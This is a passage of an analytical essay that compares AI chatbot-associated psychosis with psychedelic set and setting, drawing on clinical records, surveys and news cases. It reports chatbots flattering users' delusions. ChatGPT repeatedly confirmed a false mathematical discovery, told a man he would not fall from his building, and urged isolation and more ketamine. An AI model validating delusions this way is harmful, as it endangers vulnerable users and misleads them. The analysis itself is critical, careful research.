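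In the first large search of medical records for chatbot-linked harm, Østergaard's team in Denmark searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 on 53,974 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. They found mentions in the notes of 126 patients and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Some patients had used a chatbot to count calories or look up suicide methods, which has little to do with psychosis.

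The 38 patients were 0.07% of those screened. OpenAI also estimates that 0.07% of its users have possible psychosis or mania in a given week, but the match is a coincidence, since the Danish figure is a share of patients over almost three years and OpenAI's is a share of all users in one week. The Danish figure is probably an undercount, like the Vanderbilt one. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their illness or ease loneliness.

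In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard argues that chatbots are "risky if you have a severe mental illness", such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is sensible advice from a doctor, but the records cannot show that such people are at greater risk than others, because everyone in the study was a psychiatric patient. A drug trial that excludes such patients has the opposite limitation.

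The Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), compared the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened through chatbot use with 17 who had used a chatbot neutrally, for example to find recipes. All of them had a psychotic disorder. Most chatbot research lacks a comparison group like the 17, who came to no apparent harm.

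| | Psychosis worsened by a chatbot (28) | Neutral use (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | 82% |
| Earlier suicide attempt | 18% | 41% |
| Had taken psychiatric medication | 89% | 94% |
| In a first episode of psychosis | 61% | 18% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot early in a psychotic illness. This is plausible, since someone who has had several episodes may have learned to distrust sudden revelations, and may have a psychiatrist and relatives who recognize the signs.

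However, the way doctors write notes could produce the same pattern. During a first episode, they look for a cause and take a full history, so they are more likely to record weeks of intense chatbot use. A long-term patient has years of appointments in which they might mention something minor, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe. The study also doesn't show that most of the 28 patients had been mentally healthy. A first episode of psychosis can follow years of depression, and 86% of these patients had a history of outpatient treatment, although that may include treatment for the psychosis itself.

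The publicised cases include people with and without a history of mental illness. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists an adult with bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder who used a chatbot as a mental health aid and ended up in hospital with psychosis. It also lists a 30-year-old autistic man with no earlier psychiatric incidents who sent more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours and was repeatedly hospitalised with grandiose delusions.

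A survey avoids relying on people who have already become ill. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) gave 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 a questionnaire about early signs of psychosis and classed 28% as at elevated risk. This group was no more likely than the others to have tried a chatbot. But among users, 22% of the elevated-risk group used one several times a day, compared with 10% of the low-risk group, and 46% saw it as a therapist, compared with 22%.

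They were also more likely to report experiences resembling delusions. About 18% said they had discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI, compared with 4% of the low-risk group, and 17% said AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them, compared with 3%. Some of this is circular, because a person who scores high for suspicious thoughts on one questionnaire will probably express suspicion about AI on the next. People can also agree with some items without being delusional. Nearly 15% of the low-risk group agreed that AI is basically a way for the powerful to try to control everyone else, a political opinion that healthy people also hold.

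Buck and Maheux cannot tell whether heavy use worsened the symptoms or the symptoms led to heavy use. But their survey shows that many vulnerable people bring suspicious and grandiose ideas to chatbots, so how chatbots reply to these ideas matters even if chatbots never create them.

### New illness, hastened illness or a new subject

There are three ways to explain why someone becomes psychotic while using a chatbot. The chatbot may cause an illness that the person would otherwise never have had. It may bring forward or worsen an illness that was already developing. Or it may only supply the subject of the delusions, so that a man who would have had delusions about the radio in 1950 now has them about ChatGPT. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) defines AI-associated psychosis as the "onset or worsening" of symptoms, so the label alone doesn't distinguish the first possibility from the second.

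The third possibility certainly occurs. Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients whose chatbot use had made them worse, and another 28 with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. People can pick up the idea of an all-seeing AI from the news. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who thought that their phones or social media platforms were reading their thoughts. It adds that chatbots make it especially easy to imagine an intention behind the words because they answer in natural language.

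There is also good evidence from individual cases that chatbots can worsen mental illness, including the case of the man who turned to a chatbot after taking psychedelics. According to *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, his doctors regarded the chatbot as one of several influences on his illness, not the main cause.

Evidence for entirely new illness is weaker. The best case is the Danish student who became manic after eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. Unlike Ms. A, the woman looking for her brother, he had mostly been sleeping about eight hours a night, according to his smartwatch. But he was under strain from a thesis he had to finish, new diagnoses of serious illness in both his parents, and the approaching death of another close relative. He recovered without taking the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed, and his symptoms eased while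 he was still corresponding with ChatGPT in hospital. The first fact might suggest a brief reaction to the chatbot, but the second counts against it. He had also been healthy for only seven months, which is too short to rule out bipolar disorder because years can pass between episodes.

Clinicians have tried to sort cases into these categories, with limited success. Bergson and colleagues put nobody in their "coauthor" category, for chatbots that develop a harmful story together with the user, which is unsurprising because a doctor's note seldom contains the conversation. The clinicians who coded the Human Line Project reports suspected a new mental illness in 44.9% of them and a worsening of an old one in 11.4%. But Morrin and colleagues report that agreement between pairs of raters on new illness was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so brief accounts evidently do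 not contain enough information to tell whether an illness is new.

Other kinds of evidence could separate the explanations, because they predict different things.

| What chatbots do | People who ever become ill | Age at first episode | Course of the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause new illness | More | Could rise or fall | Few relapses in people who then avoid chatbots |
| Bring illness forward | No change | Lower | Later episodes without a chatbot |
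| Worsen illness | No change | No change | Longer or more severe episodes |
| Supply the subject | No change | No change | No change, but more delusions about AI |

National health registers could track the first two columns, but a small effect would be hard to detect. In a country that normally has 1,500 first episodes of psychosis a year, chance alone would move the total by up to about 75 in either direction in most years, so 30 extra cases caused by chatbots could easily go unnoticed. Researchers would also need decades to distinguish new cases from early ones, because an illness that begins five years early looks like an extra case until those five years have passed.

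Following patients after they recover would take less time. In psychedelic research, Sabé and colleagues found that 13.1% of people with a psychedelic-induced psychosis later developed schizophrenia. In those people, the drug may have revealed or hastened an illness they would have developed anyway. The other 87% did not develop schizophrenia, which suggests that many such episodes are not early signs of it, unless the studies stopped following people too soon. A similar follow-up of chatbot users would be informative, particularly if it recorded whether they went back to chatbots.

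If chatbots make people ill who had no particular vulnerability, harmed users should have relatives with psychosis or bipolar disorder about as often as other users do. In the survey by Simonsson and colleagues, 21% of adults had such a relative. A much higher rate among harmed users, for example 50%, would suggest that they were already likely to become ill, while a rate near 21% would greatly strengthen the case that chatbots cause new illness. Researchers could ask about this in one extra question, provided they also asked unharmed users.

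### Age

Young people have more reason to be careful with psychedelics, mainly because schizophrenia and bipolar disorder often begin between the late teens and the late twenties. The three men whose lasting psychotic symptoms began with a bad mushroom trip were all in that age range.

However, age does not clearly change the drug's effect. In Ontario, care involving hallucinogens was associated with a similar relative increase in mania among people aged 14 to 24 and those aged 25 to 65. Bhatt and colleagues found no significant link between age and psychiatric admission. If the relative increase is the same at every age, young people still have a larger absolute increase wherever their starting risk is higher.

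Age is a worry with chatbots because, as *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes, people use generative AI most at about the age when schizophrenia begins to develop. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) cites a survey of almost 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17, a quarter of whom had used chatbots for mental health support.

Aquilina describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions of grandeur, hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Over three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which told her that someone she liked returned her feelings and suggested she had supernatural powers. She had also had a cold, a low fever and fluctuating confusion, and had not slept at all for a week. Fever and confusion can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain, so her case is poor evidence about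 what chatbots do to healthy teenagers.

The people in the larger samples are older than one might expect.

| Source | Group | Median age |
|---|---|---|
| Danish records | Patients with possible harm from chatbots | 28 |
| Danish records | All psychiatric patients | 27 |
| Bergson and colleagues | Psychosis worsened by a chatbot | 27.5 |
| Bergson and colleagues | Neutral use | 29 |
| Morrin and colleagues | People in the Human Line Project reports | 35 |

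In both sets of medical records, the harmed patients were about the same age as the comparison patients. There is no sign here that chatbots are more harmful to younger people, although the groups are small. In the Human Line Project reports, a quarter of the people were over 45 and only 7% were under 18.

The median age of 35 in those reports fits poorly with the explanation that chatbots merely coincided with illnesses about to begin, since most of the people affected should then have been in their late teens or twenties. But many of the reports concern harms other than psychosis, and some concern people who had been ill before. Older people may also be overrepresented because they are more likely than students to have a partner who fills in a form about them. Among people who wrote about themselves, the median age was 30.

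### Screening

A drug trial can screen strictly because it needs only a few dozen volunteers, and a clinician can interview each of them and turn away anyone who seems vulnerable. The same rules would exclude many people if applied to the whole population. In the sample surveyed by Simonsson and colleagues, 5.5% had a psychotic or bipolar disorder, and 21% had a close enough relative with one to be excluded from a trial. Refusing a fifth of applicants slows a trial's recruitment somewhat, but a company with a billion users would have to refuse about 200 million of them.

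Excluding only people with a psychotic disorder would probably miss most cases, although it sounds more practical. If 1% of all users have such a disorder, the Human Line Project figures imply that their risk is about nine times that of other users. If the risk were 90 per 100,000 for them and 10 per 100,000 for everyone else, chatbots would harm 9,000 people with a psychotic disorder and 99,000 without one among a billion users. A perfect ban would prevent about 8% of these cases and exclude about 1,100 people for every person it protected.

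A real ban would do less, partly because someone who is becoming manic usually feels better than ever and would see no reason to tick a box marked "bipolar disorder". Most of the Vanderbilt patients were in their first episode, so they may have had no psychotic diagnosis to declare when they started. A questionnaire about early symptoms would identify some people without a diagnosis, but the one Buck and Maheux used flagged 28% of young adults, very few of whom will ever develop schizophrenia. Companies would also hold psychiatric information on hundreds of millions of people, and patients who use chatbots to understand their illness would lose that help.

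Age is simpler to check because documents can confirm it. Moore and colleagues note that Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, announced an end to open-ended role play for under-18s. Such limits would do little about psychosis, since the years of greatest risk continue well past 18. An age limit of 18 would have excluded 13 of the 185 people in the Human Line Project reports. There may still be good reasons for such limits, including self-harm and dependence among children.

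Doctors can screen for vulnerability better than companies can, since they already know who is ill. Bergson and colleagues recommend routinely asking about AI use in psychiatric appointments. The case report on the man who had taken psychedelics suggests agreeing with some patients on a plan to restrict their access to chatbots while they are acutely psychotic. Such a plan would not prevent a first episode, but it might shorten one. When the Danish student arrived at the emergency department, he mentioned that some of his ideas had come up in conversations with ChatGPT. Nobody asked him more about it, and ChatGPT kept confirming his delusions while he was on the ward.

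## Surroundings and the presence of a sober person

The doctors and nurses on the Danish student's ward were sober, but none of them had the job of following his conversation with ChatGPT. Psychedelic trials assign at least one person, and usually two, solely to watch over the volunteer for the day.

### What the monitor does

Monitors do much of their work before the volunteer takes the drug. At Johns Hopkins University, volunteers meet their monitors at least four times, for eight hours or more in total, usually over about a month. They discuss the volunteer's childhood, relationships and beliefs, and what the drug may do. The meetings are meant to build trust, because a volunteer who distrusts the monitors may come to suspect during the session that they are controlling his mind. If trust is missing, the researchers add meetings or cancel the session. In *Psilocybin produces substantial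 and sustained decreases in depression and anxiety*, a trial with cancer patients, these meetings took 7.9 hours on average.

Once the drug takes effect, the monitors say little. The volunteer lies in a room furnished like a living room, often with eyeshades and music, and a monitor asks now and then how things are going. If the volunteer becomes frightened, a monitor may hold their hand and remind them that they have taken a drug and will feel normal in a few hours. By 2008 the Johns Hopkins team had given high doses of psilocybin to 54 people, and this reassurance had been enough every time someone became acutely distressed. But all 54 had passed a psychiatric screening, and there was no comparison group that took the drug without a monitor.

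Monitors do little to check a volunteer's claims against reality. The Johns Hopkins team thinks that trying to argue someone out of a frightening state can make it worse. A volunteer who sees a demon should approach it and ask why it has come, and one who feels he is dissolving should let himself dissolve. Monitors mainly correct the belief that the state will last forever. They can leave other beliefs alone because most fade as the drug wears off. A delusion that has grown over three weeks of conversation with a chatbot has no such end point, so "surrender to the experience" would be bad advice for someone who has one.

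Preventing dangerous acts sometimes takes more than reassurance. In the Good Friday Experiment of 1962, Walter Pahnke gave psilocybin or a placebo to seminary students during a chapel service. One student walked out, believing that God had chosen him to announce an age of peace. The researchers caught him, failed to calm him and gave him an antipsychotic. He was certain rather than afraid, so he had more in common with a chatbot user on a messianic mission than with a volunteer having a bad trip. Monitors at Johns Hopkins now walk volunteers to the toilet and wait outside. The session room has no telephone, because a participant in another study used one to call a companion, and the two fled.

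If reassurance fails, the monitors can call a doctor, who may give a sedative. They treat the emergency department as a last resort, since staff who do not know these drugs can prolong a bad reaction. Afterwards a friend or relative takes the volunteer home, and a monitor discusses the experience with the volunteer, usually the next day. In the cancer trial this conversation lasted 1.2 hours on average and always took place in person. For patients who lived far away, about half of the follow-up meetings after the first drug session were by telephone or video, so some of the later support can be given remotely.

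### What the experts agree on

*An international Delphi consensus for reporting of setting in psychedelic clinical trials* (Pronovost-Morgan, Greenway and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to decide which features of the setting every trial should report. In 2023 a group led from McGill University and Imperial College London began with 89 researchers, clinicians and former trial participants from 17 countries. The group used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of surveys and see one another's anonymised answers between rounds. Each expert first listed up to ten features. The organisers condensed the 770 answers into 49 items, then kept, merged or dropped them according to whether at least 70% of the experts rated them important.

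The thirty remaining items include the number and roles of the people present, what monitors say and do, the preparation, the conversations afterwards and any support after the trial ends. Trust is a separate item. No item is specifically about whether anyone checks the participant's beliefs.

The list does not include culture, which Leary and Wallace considered a large part of setting. Only 56% of the experts rated the sociocultural context important enough to include, and some thought it too broad to report accurately. The experts also disagreed about where set ends and setting begins, and on average they estimated the overlap at 49%. Trust, for example, is hard to assign to one or the other because it is a state of mind that the surroundings produce.

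The guidelines should make trials easier to compare, since an earlier review of 33 psychedelic studies found that many did not report where they took place. But the guidelines are based on expert consensus, and Pronovost-Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to test how much each item matters. They also acknowledge that their panel included nobody who regards the psychedelic experience as just a side effect of the drug.

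### Trips without preparation or support

Outside the laboratory, some people take psychedelics with support and others without, so surveys can compare them. The best sample comes from the same survey of 2,822 American adults that was used to test family history as a moderator. In *Prevalence and associations of challenging, difficult or distressing experiences using classic psychedelics*, Simonsson, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) asked the survey's 613 psychedelic users to rate their most difficult trip on the Challenging Experience Questionnaire and tick any circumstances they associated with the difficulty. The last two columns of the table show which circumstances still mattered after adjustment for other variables.

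| Circumstance | Share who ticked it | Harder trip | Thoughts or attempts of harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 29.7% | Yes | No clear link |
| Negative mindset | 15.7% | Yes | Yes |
| No psychological support | 15.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Disagreeable company | 15.0% | No clear link | No clear link |
| Disagreeable physical surroundings | 14.5% | Yes | No clear link |
| Dose too large | 13.2% | Yes | No clear link |
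| Major life event beforehand | 6.7% | Yes | Yes |

The last column covers thoughts of hurting oneself or others, and attempts to do so, in the following days or weeks. Only about 41 people (6.7%) reported these, so the survey could easily have missed a modest link.

A lack of support is the only feature of the surroundings associated with both outcomes. Unpleasant company is associated with neither, although some later papers list it among the survey's predictors. People in unpleasant company may also have lacked support, in which case adjusting for support would remove most of the association between company and the outcomes.

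The wording of the question weakens the finding. Only 15.5% ticked "no psychological support", but far more people than that must have taken psychedelics without a therapist or trained sitter. Those who ticked it were probably the people who felt the lack of support. People who panicked alone would be more likely to tick it than people who had a pleasant time alone, so the wording creates part of the association. When asked what had helped, 20.2% of users mentioned asking a friend, only slightly more than the 18.4% who mentioned smoking cannabis.

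A second survey recorded the actual setting, but only among people who had come to some harm. *Extended difficulties following the use of psychedelic drugs* (Evans, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 608 people whose difficulties had lasted more than a day. Those who had taken the drug without a guide reported difficulties in slightly more of eight categories, such as emotional, social or perceptual problems (standardised coefficient 0.11). The full model, which also included prior diagnosis, knowledge of the dose and how hard the trip was, explained only 4% of the variation in the number of categories. Having no guide did not clearly predict how long the difficulties lasted.

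This evidence shows how difficulties vary among people who have them, so it does not show whether a guide prevents them. Of the 606 people who said where they had taken the drug, 161 (27%) had been at a guided ceremony, retreat, therapy session or clinic. If 10% of all trips are guided, people with a guide were about three times as likely as others to be in this sample. If 40% are guided, they were about half as likely.

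A guided trip is also not quite the same as a trip with a sober person present. Evans and colleagues classed a trip with friends as unguided even if one of them had taken nothing, while the shaman guiding an ayahuasca ceremony often drinks the brew too. Other people can also cause harm. Twenty-seven people described lasting hurt from how others behaved during or after the trip, and the researchers give a guide's behaviour as an example. One respondent, already severely depressed after a trip, asked a therapist for help making sense of it, got no reply and became more depressed.

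The largest contrast comes from people who inhaled 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful, short-acting psychedelic. *Inhaled 5-methoxy-N,N-dimethyltryptamine* used two online surveys to compare 362 people who had first used the drug in a structured context with 216 who had not. Psychedelic Science Review's *Supportive Context is Associated With Positive Effects From Inhaling 5-MeO-DMT* gives people's own homes, friends' homes and festivals as examples of unstructured contexts. Challenging experiences were less intense in the structured group, and 83% of that group had a complete mystical experience, compared with 54% of the others.

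However, the structured group was older than the other group (48 on average, versus 36) and included more women (45%, versus 10%). Someone who arranges a structured session may also be more careful, better prepared and more hopeful than someone who tries the drug at a festival. Even if the structure did help, we cannot tell from this comparison which part of it did.

Reporting bias can produce a similar contrast. Shaw, Yong and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethnopharmacological Use of Mescaline for Psychiatric Disorders*, found more unpleasant psychological effects in 33 people who took mescaline unsupervised than in 215 who took it under clinical supervision. They conclude that the environment contributes greatly to the results, but they also point out that doctors usually hear about unsupervised use only when it ends in a medical crisis or a call to a poison centre, which could explain the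 difference even if the environment had no effect.

### What other people do for someone in difficulty

In *Strategies for resolving challenging psychedelic experiences*, Wood, McAlpine and Kamboj (2024) studied how people get through a hard trip. They began with written accounts from 16 people who had attended psilocybin retreats. Some had talked to themselves, breathed deliberately or tried to sleep. Others remembered a facilitator touching or reassuring them, or introducing something new at a difficult moment.

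The researchers turned these strategies into a questionnaire and gave it to 529 people with psychedelic experience. Those who had found it helpful to seek support or confide in someone tended to report a stronger "emotional breakthrough", a feeling of release or resolution. But the questionnaire counted a strategy only if the person had found it helpful, so people whose trips ended well would naturally score higher. The 16 retreat guests had also qualified for the study by reporting a significant personal transformation. The study describes well what help feels like when it works, but it doesn't show that support prevents breakdowns.

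People's ordinary relationships may matter too. In the Global Psychedelic Survey, Robinson and colleagues found that people with long, disruptive difficulties had families who were less supportive of psychedelic use, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. These people were also more likely to be single and never married (41.5%, compared with 30.6% of the others), though among those with partners, the partner's view of psychedelics made no difference. A disapproving family might leave someone with nobody to talk to, but a family might equally come to disapprove after watching a relative struggle for months.

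Of the people with these difficulties, 42% sought outside support, and 79% of those found it helpful. Among everyone else who sought support, 94% found it helpful, perhaps because severe problems are harder to help with.

### Why so few trials test it

Few trials have randomly assigned the surroundings or the amount of support, and those few are small. In one from 2021, Justin Strickland and colleagues at Johns Hopkins gave psilocybin to ten smokers with two kinds of music, and neither was clearly better. The other evidence on surroundings comes mostly from comparisons without random assignment. In the Zurich data, having a PET scan was associated with more anxiety. In the online survey by Haijen and colleagues, a good setting had only a weak and uncertain association with an easier trip.

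Ordinary trials provide monitors for both the drug group and the placebo group, which is the right way to test a drug but makes it impossible to estimate the monitor's contribution. Comparing different trials does not help much either. *Effectiveness of ketamine-assisted psychotherapy as a treatment for treatment-resistant depression*, a review, divided studies into those that adapted the surroundings to make patients feel safe and those that took a more clinical approach. Both sets of studies reported largely positive results, but they also differed in other ways and often left out details of the setting, so the review could not isolate the setting's effect.

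Few researchers would leave a volunteer alone on a high dose. *Toward a framework for psychedelic clinical trials in adolescents* calls for at least two monitors at every session, one of them a licensed clinician with experience in psychotherapy. As with psychiatric screening, taking this precaution prevents researchers from testing what happens without it. They could still randomise smaller differences, such as two hours of preparation instead of eight, or a second monitor on a video link instead of in the room.

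The case for a monitor is therefore stronger for some tasks than for others. A person at the door can stop someone from wandering into traffic, and no trial is needed to show this. Calm company probably reduces panic, though this is far from proven. There is hardly any evidence that a monitor prevents a delusion from outlasting the drug.

### Alone with a chatbot

Almost everyone uses chatbots alone, so nearly every case of harm would involve someone who was alone, even if being alone did not contribute to it. Late-night use is more distinctive, but it is hard to separate from lack of sleep, as Ms. A's case shows. Her case would be better evidence about the effect of being alone if she had used ChatGPT just as intensely in the afternoons, alone and well rested.

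Withdrawal from other people matters more directly, because it removes anyone who might notice a change. It can be a symptom, since people who are becoming psychotic often avoid their families, but a chatbot can also encourage it. Al-Sibai's *People Are Taking Massive Doses of Psychedelic Drugs and Using AI* retells the case of Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old man with no history of mental illness whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged. The New York Times, which first reported the case, wrote that the chatbot advised him to take more ketamine and interact with other people as little as possible, and that he cut himself off from friends and family.

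Torres asked ChatGPT whether he could fly if he jumped from the top of his 19-storey building and believed with his whole soul that he could. It answered that if he truly believed it, "You would not fall." Keeping people away from high windows is among a psychedelic monitor's most basic duties. The advice to avoid other people also made it less likely that anyone else would keep him away from them.

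Having people nearby is not enough to prevent harm. Jim, the sign-maker, had his family around him, and they encouraged him to use his laptop even when he was plainly unwell. Relatives, friends and others wrote almost half of the Human Line Project reports, so in many cases somebody close eventually noticed the harm. Users whose families stepped in early may never have become cases, so the reports do not show that those close to the user noticed too late to help or that their company was useless.

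Loneliness could contribute to harm in two ways. A lonely person may want more from a chatbot, which makes loneliness part of their set. They may also lack a monitor, someone to tell them that their new theory makes no sense. The two often go together, but a married man who hides his conversations from his wife has no monitor even if he never feels lonely. A widow may be very lonely and still have a monitor if she reads her conversations aloud to her sister every evening. A survey that asks only how lonely people feel can't separate these two factors, so it should also ask whether anyone else has read the conversations and whether that person disagreed with them.

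### How the man with the formula got out

Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times in August 2025 on Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto who believed he had discovered a groundbreaking formula. He spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it assured him that the discovery was real. It also persuaded him that his mathematics could break the encryption protecting the internet, so he wrote to warn security experts and government agencies, but hardly anyone replied.

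Brooks finally described the theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at close to zero and added that chatbots can produce convincing but false stories. When he went back and confronted ChatGPT, it responded that the story was not true. He was devastated, but he no longer believed in the formula.

Gemini's first answer was probably better because Brooks had started a new conversation with a summary, without three weeks of shared enthusiasm, and not because Gemini was more sensible. When Hill and Freedman gave Gemini and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the existing conversation to continue, both went along with the fantasy much as ChatGPT had. This supports the idea that a chatbot user needs someone outside the conversation, who need not be human.

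Gemini also said bluntly that Brooks's belief was almost certainly false, which psychedelic monitors avoid doing. Clinicians are generally wary of directly disputing a patient's delusion because they can lose the patient's trust. But Brooks had asked the question himself, and three weeks of unanswered letters may already have made him doubtful. If he had been completely convinced, he might never have asked Gemini, or might have decided that it was too limited to understand the mathematics.

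Other accounts of recovery also involve outsiders, but in different roles. Ms. A recovered in hospital with an antipsychotic. Jim worked out what had happened to him with help from Etienne Brisson of the Human Line Project, after the worst was over. The Danish student's symptoms eased while he was still corresponding with ChatGPT. Press accounts may overrepresent people who got better because someone disagreed with them, since they have a clearer turning point to describe than people who gradually lost interest in an idea. Researchers could correct for this through interviews only if they also found people who had heard the same objections and kept believing.

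### Chatbots as trip sitters

The chatbot's two roles are easiest to see when somebody takes an actual psychedelic and asks a chatbot to watch over them. Cost is one reason people do this. *Best practices for first psychedelic experiences* (Kruger, Mersereau and colleagues, 2025) reports that a session at a licensed psilocybin centre in Oregon costs between $1,500 and $3,200, and that a full course of therapy may cost more than $9,000. Health insurance does not cover it. The paper also cites research showing that people take fewer precautions on their first trips than on later ones, so first-time users may be the least likely to arrange a sitter even though they need one most.

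Al-Sibai describes a man called Peter who took eight grams of psilocybin mushrooms, a very large dose, in 2023 with ChatGPT as a companion. The chatbot made a calming playlist and reassured him. As the trip deepened, he imagined himself as an all-seeing "higher consciousness beast" covered in eyes and existing outside reality. Peter got through the trip and considered it transformative. Other chatbots, such as TripSitAI and The Shaman, are made specifically to accompany people during trips.

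One outcome, good or bad, cannot show whether this is safe. But we can go through the monitor's tasks and ask which ones a chatbot can do.

| Task | Human monitor | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the person | Builds trust over hours and can cancel the session | Can explain the drug and suggest precautions, but cannot keep the person from taking it |
| Calming | Company, touch and a few words | Words and a choice of music |
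| Checking claims | Knows what the person took and how they normally behave | Knows mostly what the person writes |
| Preventing dangerous acts | Can stand between the person and the door | Can only advise |
| Calling for help | Can phone a doctor and describe what is happening | Usually depends on the person to make the call |
| Talking it through afterwards | Remembers the session from the outside | Is always available, but may confirm the person's own interpretation |

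Chatbots seem best suited to the task of calming people, but they can do harm if they calm someone by agreeing with him. A monitor can hold the hand of a man who thinks he is an all-seeing beast without saying whether he is one, but a chatbot has to reply in words. "You are safe, and this will wear off" would comfort him without confirming anything. A sycophantic chatbot is more likely to write "You are seeing who you really are," which might comfort him just as well but could leave him with a belief that outlasts the effects of the mushrooms.

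Macintyre raises a related concern about people who are prescribed ketamine by telehealth and take it at home with a general-purpose chatbot as their therapist. Macintyre argues that chatbots are not consistently reliable and cannot provide emergency support, and that clinicians should ask patients about such use and warn them of the dangers. The argument is based on chatbots' limitations, and the article does not report how often people are harmed. It is most convincing on emergencies, because a patient who has stopped typing might be asleep, deep in a pleasant trip or unable to breathe, and the chatbot could not tell which.

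The conversations afterwards may carry more risk of delusion than the trip itself. The man whose chatbot recast his symptoms as a spiritual awakening had turned to it to talk through his trip, which is part of a monitor's job. A human monitor who sat through the session could have told him if he had looked frightened, repeated himself or slept badly, but the chatbot had only his own account to work from.

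### Crisis lines and trusted contacts

Companies have tried to put users back in touch with other people, most simply through referrals, in which the chatbot gives a crisis line number to a user who seems suicidal. In October 2025, alongside its estimates of users in crisis, OpenAI published its models' scores on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated model replied as the company wanted in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. In a similar test on psychosis, mania and related problems, the score rose from 27% to 92%.

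These are large improvements, but automated graders produced the scores using a standard that OpenAI wrote. The scores also measure replies, not what happened to people. A referral works only if the user follows it, and someone in despair is more likely to do that than someone who thinks he has made a major discovery, such as Brooks, who would have had no reason to call a crisis line in his second week.

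A trusted contact is closer to a real monitor than a reminder to take a break, because it involves another person. The user names a friend or relative in advance, and the company alerts that person if its systems detect signs of danger. An important advantage is that the user can choose the contact while well, much as a psychedelic user picks a sitter before taking the drug. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced a version for families that can notify parents when a teenager appears to be in acute distress.

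False alarms are a serious problem. If a detection system made as many mistakes as the hypothetical one for psychosis and mania, about five in six alerts would frighten a family needlessly, and some users would hide their conversations or switch to another chatbot. A company could send fewer alerts by setting a higher threshold or having staff review each case first, but it would then miss more people who needed help. Systems that look for distress would also tend to miss elated users. A trusted contact who does receive an alert also has to know what to do.

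A new feature should be judged by whether it reduces harm, which companies can test much more easily than psychedelic researchers can. Withholding a monitor from someone on a high dose of LSD would be reckless, but a company can first offer a new feature to a random half of its users. Detecting a halving of such a rare harm would require hundreds of thousands of people, or more if many ignored the feature, but a company with a billion users could recruit that many in a day. It would be harder to find out who had a breakdown, because that information is in hospital records rather than the chat logs.

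## Amount of use and the design of the chatbot

A company that can offer a new feature to a random half of its users can also change the chatbot itself or limit how long people talk to it. In Zinberg's scheme, the chatbot corresponds to the drug and the time people spend talking to it corresponds to the dose. The phrase "set and setting" leaves out both.

### Dose and fear on psilocybin

Dose was the strongest predictor of most drug effects in the Zurich and Basel laboratories, although in Zurich, having a brain scan predicted anxiety better than dose did. In *Dose–response relationships of psilocybin-induced subjective experiences in humans*, Hirschfeld and Schmidt (2021) combined 17 studies of healthy volunteers and fitted straight lines to the average questionnaire scores at different doses to estimate how steeply each effect rises with dose. The table shows the predicted scores, as percentages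 of the maximum, for 100 and 300 micrograms per kilogram of body weight (7 mg and 21 mg for a 70 kg person).

| Effect | 100 µg/kg | 300 µg/kg | Increase (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in perception | 21 | 52 | 30 (6 to 54) |
| Blissful loss of self | 17 | 42 | 25 (1 to 50) |
| Frightening loss of self | 7 | 25 | 18 (12 to 24) |
| Anxiety subscale | 2 | 8 | 6 (−24 to 36) |

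Hirschfeld and Schmidt conclude that dose barely changes the challenging parts of the experience. Their estimate for the anxiety subscale fits that conclusion, but its confidence interval is so wide that anxiety might also rise steeply or fall with dose. Scores on the broader scale of frightening effects, which includes loss of control, more than triple between the two doses, and this estimate has the narrowest interval of the four. A higher dose therefore seems to make sessions more frightening on average, but fear starts low and grows more slowly than vividness or bliss.

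These are averages from controlled laboratory sessions, so a few people could have had terrible experiences without shifting the lines much. Dose may also affect conviction more than fear. By the same estimates, the average volunteer reaches the usual threshold for a complete mystical experience, which includes the sense of having grasped a deep truth, at about 350 µg/kg. People in a delusional spiral are often elated, so this effect may be more relevant than fear to a comparison with chatbots.

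### What a dose of chatbot would be

Psilocybin is measured in milligrams, but chatbot use has no obvious unit. A programmer might use ChatGPT for eight hours a day to write code, while a widow talks to it for forty minutes every night about her husband. Measured in hours, the programmer's dose is twelve times as large, but few people would say that he is at twelve times the risk.

Counting messages is also an imperfect way to measure use, because people may put several questions into one typed message but ask them one at a time when speaking. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separately measured how intensely Character.AI users used chatbots, how far they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed about themselves. The study began with 1,182 people, but only 439 answered the second survey about a year later. *Always Want to Use it for Everything*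 (2026) reports that time-based measures fit poorly with young adults' own sense of whether they depend on AI.

The length of a single conversation may matter separately from total hours of use. The model processes the earlier messages before each reply, so by message 400 it is responding to a long history that a new conversation lacks. Some chatbots also have a memory that carries personal details from one conversation to the next.

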